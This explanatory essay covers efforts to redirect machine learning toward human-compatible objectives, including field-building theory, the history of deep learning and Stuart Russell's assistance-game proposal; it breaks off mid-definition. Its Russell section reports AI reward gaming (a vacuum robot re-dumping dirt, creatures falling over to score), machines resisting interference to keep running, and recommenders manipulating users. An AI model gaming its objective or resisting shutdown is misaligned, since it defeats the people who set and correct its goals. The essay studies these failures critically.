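# Redirecting machine learning research toward human-compatible objectives: field-building as a strategy for AI safety

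## What it means to redirect a research field

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, image generators and the software that ranks search results are all built with it. Some AI researchers believe that such systems could do grave harm as they become more capable. A smaller group thinks the whole field has to change its aim, because safety projects at its edge will not prevent that harm. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to develop the means to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

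Redirecting a research field means changing what thousands of researchers regard as a good result. This is an unusual goal, because researchers mostly change a field by publishing a better result and waiting for others to copy it. It is difficult because of the way the field works day to day.

### How machine learning research works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, which researchers call parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Write the parameters as θ and the model's output for an input x as f_θ(x). Training is a search for values of θ that make the outputs good, and a computer can only run that search if "good" is a number. So the researcher picks a loss function L, which measures how far an output falls from the right answer y, and the training program adjusts θ to make the average loss over n examples as small as it can:

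$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For a language model, x is a stretch of text, y is the word that came next, and L is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

In reinforcement learning, the model isn't given the right answers. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and training raises the total reward it can expect. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of thought about AI and human extinction, note that most current systems either minimise expected loss or maximise expected reward. Either quantity is called an "objective". People choose the objective before training starts, and training then optimises it whether or not it captures what they wanted. Stuart Russell, the computer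 scientist who founded CHAI, calls this arrangement the standard model of AI and wants to replace it.

A benchmark guides what researchers work on, much as a loss guides the training of a single model. It is a shared test with a numerical score that groups use to compare methods. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. A student with a new idea trains a model, runs the benchmark and reports a higher score than the last paper did. Other groups can check the claim without agreeing on any theory. The drawback is that if no benchmark measures a particular harm, a method gets no higher score for reducing it.

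The student then sends the paper to a conference, because machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at a few annual conferences and make little use of journals. For 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest, set a deadline of 6 May and promised decisions by 24 September. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted competing papers, score each submission, and layers of more senior researchers settle disagreements. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The process is noisy. When the organisers gave a tenth of the 2014 papers to two separate committees, each committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers the other had accepted.

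NeurIPS reviews position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result, in a separate track with its own chairs and selection criteria. A paper claiming that the field pursues the wrong objectives can therefore be accepted without competing against research that pursues them. This improves its chances of publication but perhaps reduces its influence.

Research money comes from governments, foundations and companies. CHAI's sponsors are mostly philanthropic, among them Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, but the overall balance has moved towards companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that less than a decade ago a university could easily afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model, yet the breakthroughs behind GPT came from OpenAI, in 2018. A company that owns the computers can decide what to train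 without asking a reviewer. No single office can redirect machine learning, because the power to do so is spread among thousands of reviewers, a few dozen large funders and a handful of companies.

### Three aims that go under one name

Field-building means deliberate work to grow or steer a research field through people, money, problems, venues and norms, as distinct from doing the research itself. Practitioners use the term in much the same way. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its topic page *Building the field of AI safety* refers to "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. Growing and shaping are different activities, however, and the phrase covers at least three aims.

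In the plainest sense, redirecting a research field means adding safety researchers to it. People with this aim run courses, pay salaries, give career advice and count how many people end up in safety jobs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is a critical study of this work by outsiders. It describes an imagined but recognisable career in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The community it describes sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, its own research papers and prize competitions. All of this can succeed without changing the rest of machine learning. Transformer makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk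 built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

Another aim is respectability, which the field has achieved when a doctoral student can write a thesis on the risks of advanced AI without damaging her job prospects, and reviewers judge her papers on their merits. A respected topic may still be only one of many in machine learning. Burden et al. tell the history largely in terms of respectability, with speculation until about 2000, then more formal arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom that borrowed from decision theory, then a growing amount of experimental work after *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

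CHAI goes further and aims to change the objectives that all AI research assumes. If it succeeded, an engineer building a warehouse robot or a film recommender would start by assuming that the machine does not know exactly what people want, and would design it to find out. The engineer would consider this an ordinary part of the job rather than safety research.

People often offer evidence for one of these aims as if it supported another. For example, the addition of two hundred safety researchers doesn't show that anyone else in the field has changed objectives. The aims may even conflict, since a well-funded safety community makes it easier for everyone outside it to regard safety as someone else's responsibility.

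### Kuhn: change through better puzzle-solving

The best-known account of how sciences change direction is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses of his term "paradigm". In the broad sense, it covers everything a scientific community is committed to, including its theories, instruments, techniques and values. In the narrow sense, it means an exemplar, an achievement that others take as their model. Scientists draw on an exemplar for new puzzles, ways to solve them, and a standard for judging the solutions.

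Kuhn called work under a settled paradigm normal science. It resembles solving crosswords, because the solver can expect an answer to exist and has a fair idea of how to find it. Normal scientists do not test the paradigm itself. When a result does not fit (an anomaly), they ignore it or explain it away if they can, as their training disposes them to do. Kuhn thought that a crisis comes only when anomalies that obstruct scientists' work accumulate, whereas Karl Popper had held that one reproducible anomaly should be enough to reject a theory. In Kuhn's account, scientists look for a new paradigm only once there is a crisis. The new paradigm has to solve most of the anomalies while keeping nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems.

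In Kuhn's terms, the fixed objective can be seen as part of machine learning's paradigm. Researchers argue about which loss works better, but seldom about whether a machine should have a fully specified objective. Kuhn's account predicts that warnings about future systems will persuade few researchers to change this, because a catastrophe that has not happened is not an anomaly. Failures that disrupt ordinary work will persuade more of them, for instance a model that scores well on its objective but behaves so badly that its makers cannot sell it. An alternative to fixed objectives will also have to perform nearly as well as existing methods on existing benchmarks, and it will need an exemplar, meaning one impressive result that leaves behind a supply of puzzles a graduate student can solve in a year.

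Kuhn's account fits machine learning imperfectly. He wrote about sciences that explain nature, whereas machine learning is largely engineering, and a company may keep a method because it makes money. What machines should be for is also partly a question of values, which a higher benchmark score does not answer.

### Frickel and Gross: change through organisation

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) treat intellectual change as something close to a political campaign. They define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other researchers. A proposal that everybody can accept without giving anything up therefore does not count as a movement.

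They offer four propositions about when such movements arise and succeed. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the theory, identifies the mechanism behind each one.

- Movements are more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints against the central tendencies of their field. Grievance makes potential members ready to act.
- They are more likely to succeed when they can get at key resources, such as jobs, grants, prestige and rare equipment.
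- They do better with more places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits: laboratories, conferences, research retreats, university departments.
- Success depends on framing, that is, on presenting the movement's ideas so that they connect with what people in the field already care about and with their sense of who they are.

People who wanted to change AI research noticed this theory early. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed its co-author in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Frickel told him that the people most likely to use the theory were scholars hoping to redirect their own discipline. He thought the common belief that the best new ideas drive science was largely mistaken. New ideas are "necessary but insufficient", he said, and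 the ideas that succeed are those whose supporters build alliances.

According to the theory, an attempt to redirect machine learning is more likely to succeed if it is led by people the field already admires, has money for posts and computing, has a presence inside ordinary laboratories, and uses vocabulary that ordinary researchers share. Researchers should be more receptive to talk of "reliability" than of "extinction". But using shared vocabulary carries a risk that the four propositions do not cover. The more closely a movement describes its programme as what the field already does, the more easily the field can adopt the words and leave out the contentious part.

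Sustained contact also has a drawback. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites Ahmed and colleagues' observation that AI safety relies heavily on close networks, trust and reputation, and that this could produce a monoculture in which everyone holds the same assumptions. Even if these networks recruit people effectively, their members may fail to correct one another's mistakes.

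The theory is best used as a checklist. Muehlhauser describes its propositions as a starting point that looks promising in light of the cases so far, not as the product of a comprehensive analysis. Frickel himself called the theory's practical side "still under development" and warned that case studies do not yield general knowledge. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory" because the article presenting the theory lists conditions that help or hinder movements but says little about how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes.

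The two accounts disagree about what decides the outcome. Kuhn allowed that personality and nationality sometimes play a part, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he placed the deciding factors almost always inside science, in the puzzle-solving power of the rival ideas. For Frickel and Gross, the outcome depends heavily on organisation. A proposal with well-connected supporters but weak results should fail on Kuhn's account but might do well on theirs. It is hard to test the two accounts against each other in machine learning, because results there depend so much on computing power. A movement with rich backers can buy the experiments that make its ideas look good, and an observer will then struggle to tell whether it succeeded because of its money or its ideas.

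### The dispute over what counts as AI safety

Whether a field has turned towards safety depends on how safety is defined, and researchers do not agree on a definition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about existential risk and stresses the influence of effective altruism on its development. AI ethics, a neighbouring field with its own conferences, studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of relations between the two fields, which ranges from radical confrontation through disengagement and compartmentalised coexistence to "critical bridging".

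The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out three competing definitions of the field in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). Under the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that applies the techniques of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many researchers who profess the Safety Conception act on the Catastrophic Conception.

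Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition on two grounds. The first is that it explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Work on making models robust to hostile inputs, or on reading their internal computations, concerns present systems as much as future ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so separating the two divides a single phenomenon. The second ground is practical. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, and add that a narrow definition helps companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harms they cause now.

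An obvious objection to the broad definition is that work on catastrophes would lose priority. The authors reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it promised the greatest reduction in harm. This reply is weaker than it looks, because they assume that a community organised on the broad definition would rank projects purely by expected harm reduction, and such a community would naturally do well at reducing harm. A real one might drift towards whatever is easiest to measure, and the authors grant that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Someone who fears catastrophe could therefore want work on it to keep its automatic priority.

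*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also supports the broad view, but by a different method. It reviews peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, finds that they address many kinds of risk throughout a system's life, and concludes that the usual association of the field with existential risk is too narrow. This is good evidence about the published literature, but it may understate the narrower tradition. Ahmed and colleagues show that much of that tradition's discussion takes place on web forums, which a review of journals and conferences does not cover.

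Whether the same year's conference papers show success or failure can depend on how safety is defined. Safety already makes up a sizeable part of machine learning if fairness, privacy and robustness are included, but a much smaller part if only work aimed at preventing catastrophe counts. Neither count measures the most ambitious of the three aims very well, because if the whole field changed its objectives, the resulting papers would not be labelled as safety research.

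So a tally cannot do the judging alone, and each attempt to redirect machine learning has to answer four questions:

1. What was to change: the number of safety researchers, the standing of the topic, or the objectives of the field?
2. What made the alternative attractive to people who had no prior commitment to it? Frickel and Gross would look to framing and careers, Kuhn to a failure in existing methods that had begun to hurt.
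3. What made it workable, in the sense that an ordinary research group with ordinary tools could take it up and show progress?
4. What resisted it, whether benchmarks, reviewers, the cost of computing, commercial interest or honest disagreement about the risk?

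## How neural networks became the dominant approach

For most of the history of machine learning, only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image generators. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and a year later most of the entrants used neural networks. This is the best-known change of direction in machine learning, so people who want to redirect the field again treat it as a precedent. It is encouraging because a small group held an unpopular position for decades and won, but they did so under conditions that may not hold for a safety agenda.

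### The perceptron controversy

In the late 1950s the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form it multiplies each input x_i by an adjustable weight w_i, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold b:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > b$$

Training adjusts the weights until the machine's answers are correct, but for some tasks no weights work. Suppose the machine takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Each input alone must produce a "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than b. Two zeros must produce a "no", so b cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than b, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1.

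Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved results of this general kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). Both worked in symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. However, its proofs covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic guess about networks with more layers. Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the sweeping interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution and needed the legitimacy.

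Olazaran's earlier doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), describes an uneven contest. Three groups could have answered the book, but two had already left the subject, one of them when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but his main backer, the Office of Naval Research, typically had forty or fifty thousand dollars to give. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Money may not have been decisive, since one of the officials who had funded him thought the electronics of the day could not have supported the machine Rosenblatt wanted to build.

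Minsky later said that work on neural networks also stopped because he and Papert had settled all the easy conjectures and "didn't leave anything for students to do". In Kuhn's terms, the approach had run out of puzzles. The lack of work on neural networks then became an argument against them. In 1976 two founders of symbolic AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the absence of any competing hypothesis as evidence for their own.

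Neural network research survived the 1970s partly by moving out of AI and into neuroscience and psychology. As Olazaran recounts, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw used neural networks to model how nerve connections form orderly maps, and Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson used them to study memory. This work was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States. In the 1980s the Parallel Distributed Processing group, led by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, brought neural networks back into AI. The group popularised backpropagation, an algorithm that trains networks with several layers by working out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting that weight accordingly. The revival did not last, and by the early 2000s most researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and came with mathematical guarantees.

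### A test that both sides accepted

Rosenblatt and Minsky had no agreed way to settle their dispute. DARPA later provided one, for reasons that had little to do with neural networks. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw this history from archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. For decades DARPA had given a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Symbolic AI then failed to deliver what had been promised, and much of this funding ended in the late 1980s.

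In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, wanted to know what he was getting for the money. He proposed a competition in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not encountered before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams invited, the statistical model won easily. The scoring was crude because it ignored grammar and meaning, but the results settled a years-long argument about whether rules or statistics worked better.

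Other parts of the field copied the arrangement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) identifies four components of such a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Without the split, a model could get a perfect score by memorising the answers.

ImageNet had all four components on a much larger scale. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the full collection holds over 14 million labelled photographs, and the annual competition, which began in 2010, used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Models were usually scored by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the model's five best guesses. A trained person's top-5 error is about 5 per cent.

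| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Methods that predate deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet, a deep (many-layered) neural network, finished roughly ten points ahead of its nearest rival. Koch and Peterson stress how little of its design was new. It closely resembled a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, but had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Its makers could train such a large network because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games and film effects.

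*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the competition's organisers, calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks of the same family. It also notes that Fisher vectors, an older technique based on summaries of image features, still performed strongly until 2014. Researchers abandoned Fisher vectors while they still worked because they could see a better method. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a deep learning conference, in 2013, the year that *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats as the start of the new paradigm.

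The shared test sped up the switch to neural networks. Sceptics could not dismiss the result as a trick of the data, because every team had trained on the same photographs and faced the same hidden test. They could accept the result without a theory of why deep networks worked, and nobody had a good one. They could also buy a GPU, reproduce the method and improve on it slightly, which gave them a paper for the next conference. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

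### From fast conversion to monoculture

The same incentives persisted after neural networks became dominant. Conference reviewers had come to expect a paper to beat the best existing score. Once a deep network held that score, the safest project for a doctoral student was to improve that network slightly. Someone who started from a different kind of model had to match several years of other people's improvements before reviewers would take an interest.

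Bigger neural networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, and other kinds of model could not exploit GPUs and huge datasets as well. This moved influence towards the companies that owned the data and the computers. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, against a little over $6 billion from the US government. Their interviewees at large companies described scaling as the cautious choice, because adding data and computing power brought predictable improvement and searching for new ideas did not.

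Researchers gave less weight to other standards as accuracy became more important. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Tables that reported only accuracy largely replaced these graphs. Theories in favor of simple models or economical use of computing also lost influence, because enormous networks predicted better despite being neither simple nor economical.

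Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one very productive crop. To measure it, they took papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how many papers on each appeared over time. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013. The numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank.

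This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but weaker evidence of why. The curves cannot separate the influence of benchmarks from the simpler explanation that deep learning was better at most of what people wanted to do. They also don't show whether researchers gave up their old methods or newcomers never learned them. Koch and Peterson base their causal account on interviews, and they give material and organisational causes as much weight as benchmarking. The monoculture they document is one of methods. Support vector machines, one of the approaches that declined, also minimise a fixed loss, so a field with a more varied mix of models could still have shared the assumption that Russell wants to overturn.

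*Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should judge ideas rather than marginal gains on leaderboards, cites evidence that whether a method looks better than its rivals often depends on which test set the researchers happened to choose. Critics have made such points for years, but the field still uses leaderboards. This suggests that a good argument against a measure has little effect unless another measure is ready to replace it.

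### Why large fields are hard to move

Benchmarks are specific to fields like machine learning, but size alone may make any field resistant to new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to find out what happens when the number of papers published in a subject each year becomes very large.

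"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" gives two reasons to expect large fields to stagnate. Readers with too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors learn to write papers that fit. When many new ideas arrive at once, they also compete for attention, and none holds it long enough to build a following. The citation data matched these expectations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to slightly above 20 per cent over the same period of growth.

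The statistical models they fitted across subjects show how different a small field is from a very large one:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers that are highly disruptive | 8.8% | 0.6% |
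| Median time for a successful paper to enter the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it drew on. "Highly disruptive" means in the top 5 per cent on that measure. The times in the last row come only from the few papers published in 1980 that ever reached the top.

Chu and Evans do not claim to have proved that size causes the stagnation. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they explain that the cause could instead be age. A young field might explore until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, and that success might then attract the people who make the field large. They found an effect of size beyond the effect of time, which supports their case but does not rule out this alternative. They also found that veteran scholars cite the famous papers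 more as their field grows, so newcomers with a narrow education do not fully explain the pattern. Citations are a rough guide to influence, because authors often cite a famous paper mainly to tell reviewers what sort of work they are reading.

AI is one of the ten largest subjects in the data, yet it switched to deep learning in a year or two. This is consistent with the pattern in very large fields, where the few papers that become the most cited do so almost at once, as AlexNet did, and papers seem unable to get there by gradually gaining readers. A blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), argues that new tools still spread quickly if a single researcher or small laboratory can easily check them, as with deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, while new theoretical ideas spread much less easily. A proposal about what machines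 should be for looks more like a theoretical idea than a tool, unless somebody turns it into software that visibly works.

### Hardware, software and lock-in

Lock-in occurs when accumulated tools, papers, skills and measures make an established approach easier to continue than to replace. A researcher who sticks with neural networks need not be stubborn or committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting money already spent affect a decision about what to do next. Her years of practice, her group's code and the public datasets all make her next paper on neural networks easier to produce. An equally promising rival method might take her a year of work before she had anything to publish.

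Hardware is part of the accumulated stock. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the phrase "the hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, whatever its merits. Hardware has both hindered and helped neural networks. Rosenblatt's generation built special-purpose analogue machines just as digital computers, which suited symbolic AI, were becoming fast and cheap. As Olazaran notes, the big symbolic AI laboratories also monopolised access to digital computers. In the 2000s, the video game industry was mass-producing chips that happened to be good at the matrix multiplications neural networks need. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 how much these chips could speed up training.

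After 2012, companies deliberately developed tools for neural networks. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes how an approach's popularity changes the resources available to everyone. Google and Facebook developed free software, TensorFlow and PyTorch, that made neural networks much easier to build, and Nvidia advertised chips designed to train them. The paper also reproduces an OpenAI analysis in which the computing power behind landmark results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Each investment made neural networks easier or cheaper to use, which attracted more users and justified further investment.

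Commitment to an approach also affects how researchers interpret its failures. If a neural network performs badly, its designer can blame too little data or computing power and keep the basic approach. Dotan and Milli give the example of causal reasoning. Other kinds of model were often better at it, and many researchers responded by trying to improve neural networks. Researchers could respond to safety failures in the same way. If a system trained on a fixed objective behaves badly, the easiest response is to adjust the objective and train again, and engineers who do this successfully have less reason to ask whether the objective should be fixed at all.

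A proposal for safer AI has an advantage if it can use the same chips and software libraries as other machine learning work, but it may then inherit the assumptions built into them.

### How far the precedent carries over

Neural networks became dominant by doing better on a measure the field already used. Researchers who disliked them in 2012 still wanted low error on ImageNet, so AlexNet gave them a reason to change their minds without changing their goals. A safety agenda can spread the same way wherever the safer method also scores higher on an existing measure. If the safer method is less accurate, or prevents a harm that no benchmark measures, researchers have no such reason to switch, and leaderboards favor the existing methods. This problem is greatest for CHAI's aim of replacing fixed objectives, which would require rebuilding whole subfields and which existing benchmarks were not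 designed to reward.

Dotan and Milli would say that this account makes deep learning's 2012 victory look too clear-cut. In their view, committing to one kind of model involves opinions about which problems matter and what counts as a better solution, so no comparison is neutral. ImageNet was far larger than earlier academic datasets, and some of the losing methods did better on small datasets. After AlexNet, researchers increasingly compared models in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning was strongest.

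The standards for judging methods did shift in favour of neural networks, but mostly after they had won the ImageNet competition. By then, accuracy on unseen data had been the accepted standard for two decades, and supporters of other methods had entered the competition willingly. A safety method that won on ordinary performance might in time shift the field's standards too, though its supporters could hardly count on it.

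The DARPA competitions of the late 1980s are a closer precedent for deliberately changing how a field measures success. Researchers, including one who complained that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again", went along with DARPA's new measure because money was scarce and DARPA had it. The measure was also easy to apply, since anyone can count correctly transcribed words. Safety advocates have no equivalent of DARPA, because no single funder can now set the standard for the whole field. The harm that worries them most is also much harder to score than a transcript, although researchers have since written benchmarks for parts of the problem.

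There is also reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from the decades of perseverance. People tell the story of neural networks because it ended well, and nobody has counted the minority approaches whose supporters were just as patient but wrong. The wait also did limited harm, since the world only went without some useful technology during the forty-three years between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a decade or two cannot plan on taking that long to persuade the field.

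## Stuart Russell's proposal to redefine AI

Stuart Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley and wrote, with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, possibly the most popular AI textbook in the world. From 1995, students learned from it how to build machines that achieve the objectives people give them. Russell now thinks such machines are the wrong thing to build. He is an admired insider who objects to his field's central assumption, the kind of person Frickel and Gross expected to start a movement. He wants every branch of AI to give up that assumption.

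### Where the fixed objective came from

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the assumption to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end for granted. Later thinkers made the idea quantitative. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld proposed maximising expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility, a measure of what an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

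The founders of AI needed a definition of intelligence, and the one that prevailed came from this theory of rational action. Under that definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so their designers must supply them. A route planner receives a destination and a rule for comparing routes, and a reinforcement learning program receives a reward function. Russell calls this approach the standard model. He points out that control engineers, statisticians and economists also optimise quantities fixed in advance, so his criticism applies well beyond machine learning.

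### Why fixed objectives fail

Russell accepts that the standard model has been very successful. It suits chess and Go, where the rules state the whole objective, but in the real world designers leave things out of the objective. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell described Karl Sims's attempt to evolve fast-running creatures in a simulation. As he recalled it, Sims scored each creature by the top speed of its centre of mass, and the simulation produced enormously tall trees that scored well by falling over.

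These failures did no harm, because the programs were weak and could affect little. Russell argues that harm grows with competence. A better optimiser finds more ways to raise its score, including ways its designers never thought of, and is better at preventing interference. Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to keep running because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The argument requires a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely, but the machine doesn't have to be conscious or malicious.

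Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is clicks, it can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by gradually changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell told 80,000 Hours that this account was hypothetical, since he had not seen the companies' code. The example is good evidence that companies deploy objectives they later regret, but weaker evidence for the claim about competence, because the software he describes is very simple.

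David Leslie, reviewing Russell's 2019 book in *Nature*, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in the *New York Times*, doubted that a machine could be truly intelligent and still pursue an absurd goal. In Russell's thought experiment, a machine restores the oceans' chemistry by suffocating humanity, and Leslie saw no intelligence in that. Russell replies that researchers already build systems whose skill is independent of their goal. He can train a program to checkmate its opponent or, by reversing the reward, to lose as quickly as possible, and the program has no mechanism for rejecting either goal. This is true of the systems he describes, but it doesn't establish what a much more general machine would do.

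Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's centre, CHAI, had a more practical reason for optimism. He expected AI to develop gradually, so that researchers would notice problems and fix them properly. Russell replied that people had noticed the problems with social media but had not fixed them.

### Uncertainty about the objective

Russell wants to define AI as the building of machines that pursue our objectives. Those objectives are in us, so the machine cannot be certain what they are. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) states this as three principles for designers: the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" to include commands, requests,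 choices, failures to act, and even the objects and institutions people have made.

Uncertainty about the objective does not change a machine's behavior if the machine can never learn more. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to a person, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A machine that can never find out which should value the action at the average, 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and it will then behave exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell thinks this standard result helps to explain why researchers paid so little attention to uncertain objectives. The result no longer holds once the machine can get evidence about the true value, because a machine that can ask a question or watch someone frown may do better by waiting. Russell therefore sees this flow of information about preferences while the machine is running as the main difference between his model and the standard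 one. The standard model remains as a special case for tasks whose objective people can write down in full.

### The assistance game

The mathematical version of the proposal grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped develop around 2000. In this method, a program observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using the method to align a robot with a person. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if she were alone, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

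They replaced it with a game for two players, a human H and a robot R:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each θ in it is one possible version of what the human wants (and has nothing to do with the θ that stood for a neural network's parameters earlier).
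- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward for a pair of actions in state s if θ is the true parameter. The symbol R does double duty here for the reward function and the robot.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ are drawn at random, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

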